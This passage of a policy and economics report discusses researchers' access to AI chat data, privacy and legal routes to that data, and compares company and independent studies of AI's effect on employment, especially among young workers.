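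The Observatory's own sample is too uneven to establish how people use AI. People may hesitate to donate their most sensitive chats, and the seven collections came from users recruited in different ways, so a different mix would change the 48%. The project releases its labels, which cover 145 features, but does not redistribute the chats. Researchers who want to check a label must go back to the original collections, if they are still available.

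### Demands, objections and the law

Several groups want access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to collect data on how people use AI. The policy writer Anton Leicht would require AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies, according to MINT Research's summary of his proposals. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asks lawmakers to protect people's ability to donate their chats to researchers. Anthropic agrees with part of this and says real oversight needs outsiders who ask their own questions.

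Privacy is the most serious objection to releasing conversations. Nicholas, who wrote the CDT report, contrasts social media, where much behaviour is public, with chatbots, which people mostly use in private. The patient whose details our bookkeeper pasted in never agreed to any research. Totals are much safer to release. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's outputs, and they failed. That result supports releasing more totals, but it is weak evidence on whether conversations can be released safely.

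Secure research facilities are a possible compromise. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in controlled centres, and its staff check the results for private information before the results leave the centre. A similar centre for AI could let two outsiders read a few hundred random chats and measure how often the classifier was wrong, without copying any chats. Companies could start with users who consent. METR's sample in the pilot came from people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, though agreeing to that is different from agreeing to let a researcher read their chats.

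Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since a rival could use detailed usage figures to see which products are growing. That risk is smaller if companies give the data to a statistical agency instead of publishing it, because agencies already hold firms' confidential revenue and payroll figures. Cost may be the harder problem. Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive, largely because of the safeguards, and has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme. A shared facility could spread some of the cost across companies, but it would need funding.

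Existing law helps researchers mainly by letting users share their own data. Article 15 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues used this right to collect about 138,000 conversations from 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). Half of the participants lived in the United States, so the method seems to depend partly on OpenAI offering exports to people whom the regulation doesn't normally cover. The method also can't capture business API traffic.

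The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers demand data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Their research must concern certain risks, such as illegal content, threats to elections and harm to public health, and effects on employment are not among them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models for regulators but gives academics no comparable right to usage data.

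In the United States, senators have proposed a right of access for researchers in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but that bill is about social media. Another bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act of November 2025, would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. This would help economists count lost jobs but would not give them access to any AI company's usage data.

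## Company findings compared with independent employment studies

Economists can study job losses without chat logs, because payroll records, government surveys and job advertisements give some evidence of whether employers are hiring. Outsiders can't reproduce most of the companies' usage figures, but they can compare the companies' conclusions about jobs with results from these other sources.

### Stanford's canaries

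The best-known independent result comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six US workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment by age before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such fall. The estimate adjusts for changes in overall employment at each firm, so shrinkage at firms with many young programmers can't by itself explain the decline.

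In August 2026 the three released a revision, which they summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They found no sign of job losses across the economy but put the gap for young workers at 19%. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. If employment in each set started at 100, it would now be 89 in the first and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% below 110. So roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

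The rise from 13% to 19% overstates the change, because the newer figure doesn't adjust for firms' overall hiring. By the newer measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in about a year. The researchers also report that, after improving their data processing, the estimates that do make this adjustment still point in the same direction but depend more on the exact specification. This is a substantial concession, because the adjustment was much of what made the original result convincing.

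In their revised abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic studied unemployment using the US government's monthly household survey. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's data. This version of the measure counts a task fully if people automate it and half if they work on it with Claude. Unemployment in the two groups has moved similarly since ChatGPT's release. The method can detect a difference of about one percentage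 point, so it would catch a white-collar recession but could miss a smaller difference.

Massenkoff and McCrory's result for young workers is closer to Stanford's. People aged 22 to 25 have started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop they call "just barely statistically significant". Older workers show no such drop. TechInformed reported that Massenkoff and McCrory first published the chart of job starts with the labels for the two groups swapped, and corrected it on 8 March.

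The two results are compatible. Many graduates who can't find a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and others stop looking, so neither group raises the unemployment rate of an exposed occupation.

*The AI jobs transition framework*, an April 2026 OpenAI study by Richmond, sorts 921 occupations by how AI might affect them in the short term. It puts 18% of jobs at higher risk of automation and 24% in occupations that may shrink as the work is reorganised. Another 12% could grow, and 46% are likely to change less. Richmond stresses that these are not forecasts. OpenAI's own models produced two of the main inputs, an assessment of whether each occupation needs a human and an estimate of how much demand would rise if its output became 10% cheaper.

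Richmond checks the categories against ChatGPT data and finds about three times as much use in the high-risk jobs as in the jobs with less immediate change. This check is weaker than it seems, because the two measures overlap. An occupation counts as high-risk partly because AI could do most of its tasks, and only tasks that AI could do can count towards its usage score. In the high-risk jobs, AI could help with 90% of working time and the usage score is 23.8%. In the jobs with less immediate change, the figures are 27.4% and 6.4%. People in both groups therefore use ChatGPT for about a quarter of the work it could help with.

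The study's unemployment figures are more informative. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points among people in high-risk jobs and by 0.6 points among those in jobs with less immediate change. If AI were already putting many people out of work, one would expect a larger rise among people in high-risk jobs.

### Interest rates and timing

Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) challenge the Stanford study in *Looking for the Ladder*, arguing that the decline in employment it found began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. In more than 238 million US job postings collected by the data firm Lightcast, postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall in employment that the Stanford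 team observed among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023. OpenAI did not offer a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August.

They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to hurt only young workers. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody was hired or lost a job for a year, everyone would get a year older and there would be no new 22-year-olds. The group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, while older groups would stay about the same size. If AI were replacing juniors in particular, one would expect postings for junior roles to fall faster than those for senior roles, but the two fell roughly in parallel.

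Google has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the acknowledgements thank several of its executives. But the data are not Google's, and researchers elsewhere reached a similar result from different records. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. AI exposure appeared to have a large effect after the launch when they left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant once they included them.

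New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so the team also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released. The researchers are not complete outsiders, since their affiliations include Microsoft's AI Economy Institute and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produced the Canaries study.

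The Stanford authors replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Both they and the Google economists draw on work by Gregor Zens and colleagues about which jobs suffer when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data and found that occupations more exposed to generative AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Both findings may be right, because the jobs that older technology could automate are not the ones chatbots affect most. The data use broad occupational categories and don't separate workers by age.

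When the Stanford economists controlled for changes at each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The Google economists therefore seem to be largely right about 2022 and 2023. Interest rates explain the later period less well, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. Google's data on postings ends in August 2025 and the data on unemployment claims ends in October 2025, so neither study covers the most recent widening.

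### Employer or method?

Government and university researchers have mostly been cautious too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some effect on early-career workers. Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment in its October 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found less early-career hiring in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some of these trends may have begun earlier.

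| Study | Employer or affiliation | Data | Result for exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Stanford | Payroll records | 19% employment gap at ages 22–25 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Household survey | No clear rise in unemployment, but 14% fewer job starts at ages 22–25 |
| Richmond | OpenAI | Household survey | Unemployment rose less in high-risk jobs than in those facing less change |
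| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Google | Job postings | Decline began in spring 2022 |
| Frank and colleagues | Universities, Microsoft, Revelio Labs | Unemployment claims, LinkedIn profiles | Decline began before ChatGPT |

The conclusions seem to depend more on the data and method than on the researcher's employer. Studies of unemployment among workers of all ages find little effect from AI, whether the author works at Anthropic, OpenAI or Yale. Researchers who study young people's hiring, including Anthropic's economists, tend to find a decline. Google's result on timing also has support from university researchers.

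The employer could still influence what researchers choose to measure. A company that wanted reassuring results could study only overall unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory made unemployment their main outcome, but they also reported a less reassuring result on hiring. The comparison covers only published studies, so it can't detect selective publication.

### Platform selection

According to a Brookings review, the evidence on AI and jobs is inconclusive, partly because results can depend on which measure of AI exposure a researcher uses. Measures built from chat logs have the added problem of platform selection, meaning that one company's users differ from the workforce as a whole.

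*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports large differences between occupations' shares of consumer conversations with Claude and their shares of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations but 3.4% of employment, a ratio of 9.4. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of 0.08.

Yin and Ogut tested how much platform selection affects one of Anthropic's published results. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that the US government projects slower job growth to 2034 in occupations with higher observed exposure. Yin and Ogut calculated that projected growth over the decade is 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure. To correct for platform selection, they divided each occupation's exposure score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. This reduced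 the difference to 0.38 points, so nearly half of the original association was due to differences in who uses Claude.

The correction also changes which occupations look most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, but customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the corrected one. A government that used the original ranking to distribute retraining money would send much more of it to well-paid graduates than if it used the corrected ranking.

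Yin and Ogut can correct for which occupations appear in the logs, but not for which tasks people bring from each occupation, because nobody has suitable data. They assume that both kinds of selection bias the result in the same direction. If so, they argue, the true association lies between 0.38 and 0.70 points. Dividing by the ratio may also overcorrect. Anthropic counts a task as covered once it sees enough use, so having nine times as many programmers doesn't make their score nine times as high. Programmers score 75%, and dividing by 9.4 would give 8%, which seems far too low. Both estimates concern a government projection, so neither measures jobs that AI has already eliminated.

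Yin and Ogut also looked at actual employment, using census survey data from 2015 to 2024. When they based exposure on Claude's consumer conversations, employment after 2022 was lower in more exposed occupations. When they used business traffic from the API, it was higher, but that estimate is not statistically significant, so the reversal could be noise. Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences between the users, because Anthropic classifies both kinds of data in the same way. Computer and mathematical work makes up 52% of the business traffic, compared with 32% of the consumer conversations. Businesses also automate more, which could contribute to the reversal.

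Surveying workers directly doesn't settle the question. When Yin and Ogut replaced the chat data with a survey of who uses AI at work, each standard deviation increase in use was associated with projected job growth that was 1.67 points faster.

Reweighting cannot recover people who have left the data, so Mishkin was right to warn policymakers that chats give only a partial picture. If the dental practice buys an agent to write its payment reminders and dismisses the bookkeeper, her conversations stop, and the consumer data show less AI use in bookkeeping even though AI has replaced a bookkeeper. The agent's requests may appear in an AI company's API traffic, but nothing there would show that a person used to do the work. The practice's payroll records would show that she had gone, but not why.

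For the same reason, usage data can't establish that AI is leaving jobs intact. Tiku reports that in July 2026 major news outlets repeated a Google finding that AI was helping workers and not replacing them. Google's data on how people use AI may support the claim that it helps workers, but they are poor evidence that it isn't replacing them.

### Stanford's own ties to the companies

Stanford doesn't sell a chatbot, but its study relies on AI companies' work. Its main charts use an exposure measure from a paper that OpenAI researchers, including Mishkin, helped write. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google studies use the same measure, at least in part, so a flaw in it could affect all four. The Stanford team also uses Anthropic's index to find that the declines occur mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks. That finding therefore depends on how Claude labels conversations and is affected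 by the platform selection that Yin and Ogut describe.

ADP's payroll data are proprietary too, so critics who doubt the 19% gap can look for it in government data but can't freely download the records and repeat the calculation. ADP seems to have less at stake in the answer than an AI company does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also updates the main results every month on a public dashboard, which makes it harder to withhold an unwelcome change unnoticed.

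The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for the Canaries study lists no funder or outside interests for its authors. The Lab's website has a section for corporate affiliates. This is not evidence that a sponsor influenced the study, and the authors have published several findings that weaken their main result. But Yin and Ogut name their funder, the US Department of Education, and declare that they have no relevant financial interests. A similar statement beside the Canaries study would let readers judge its independence by the standard they apply to the companies.
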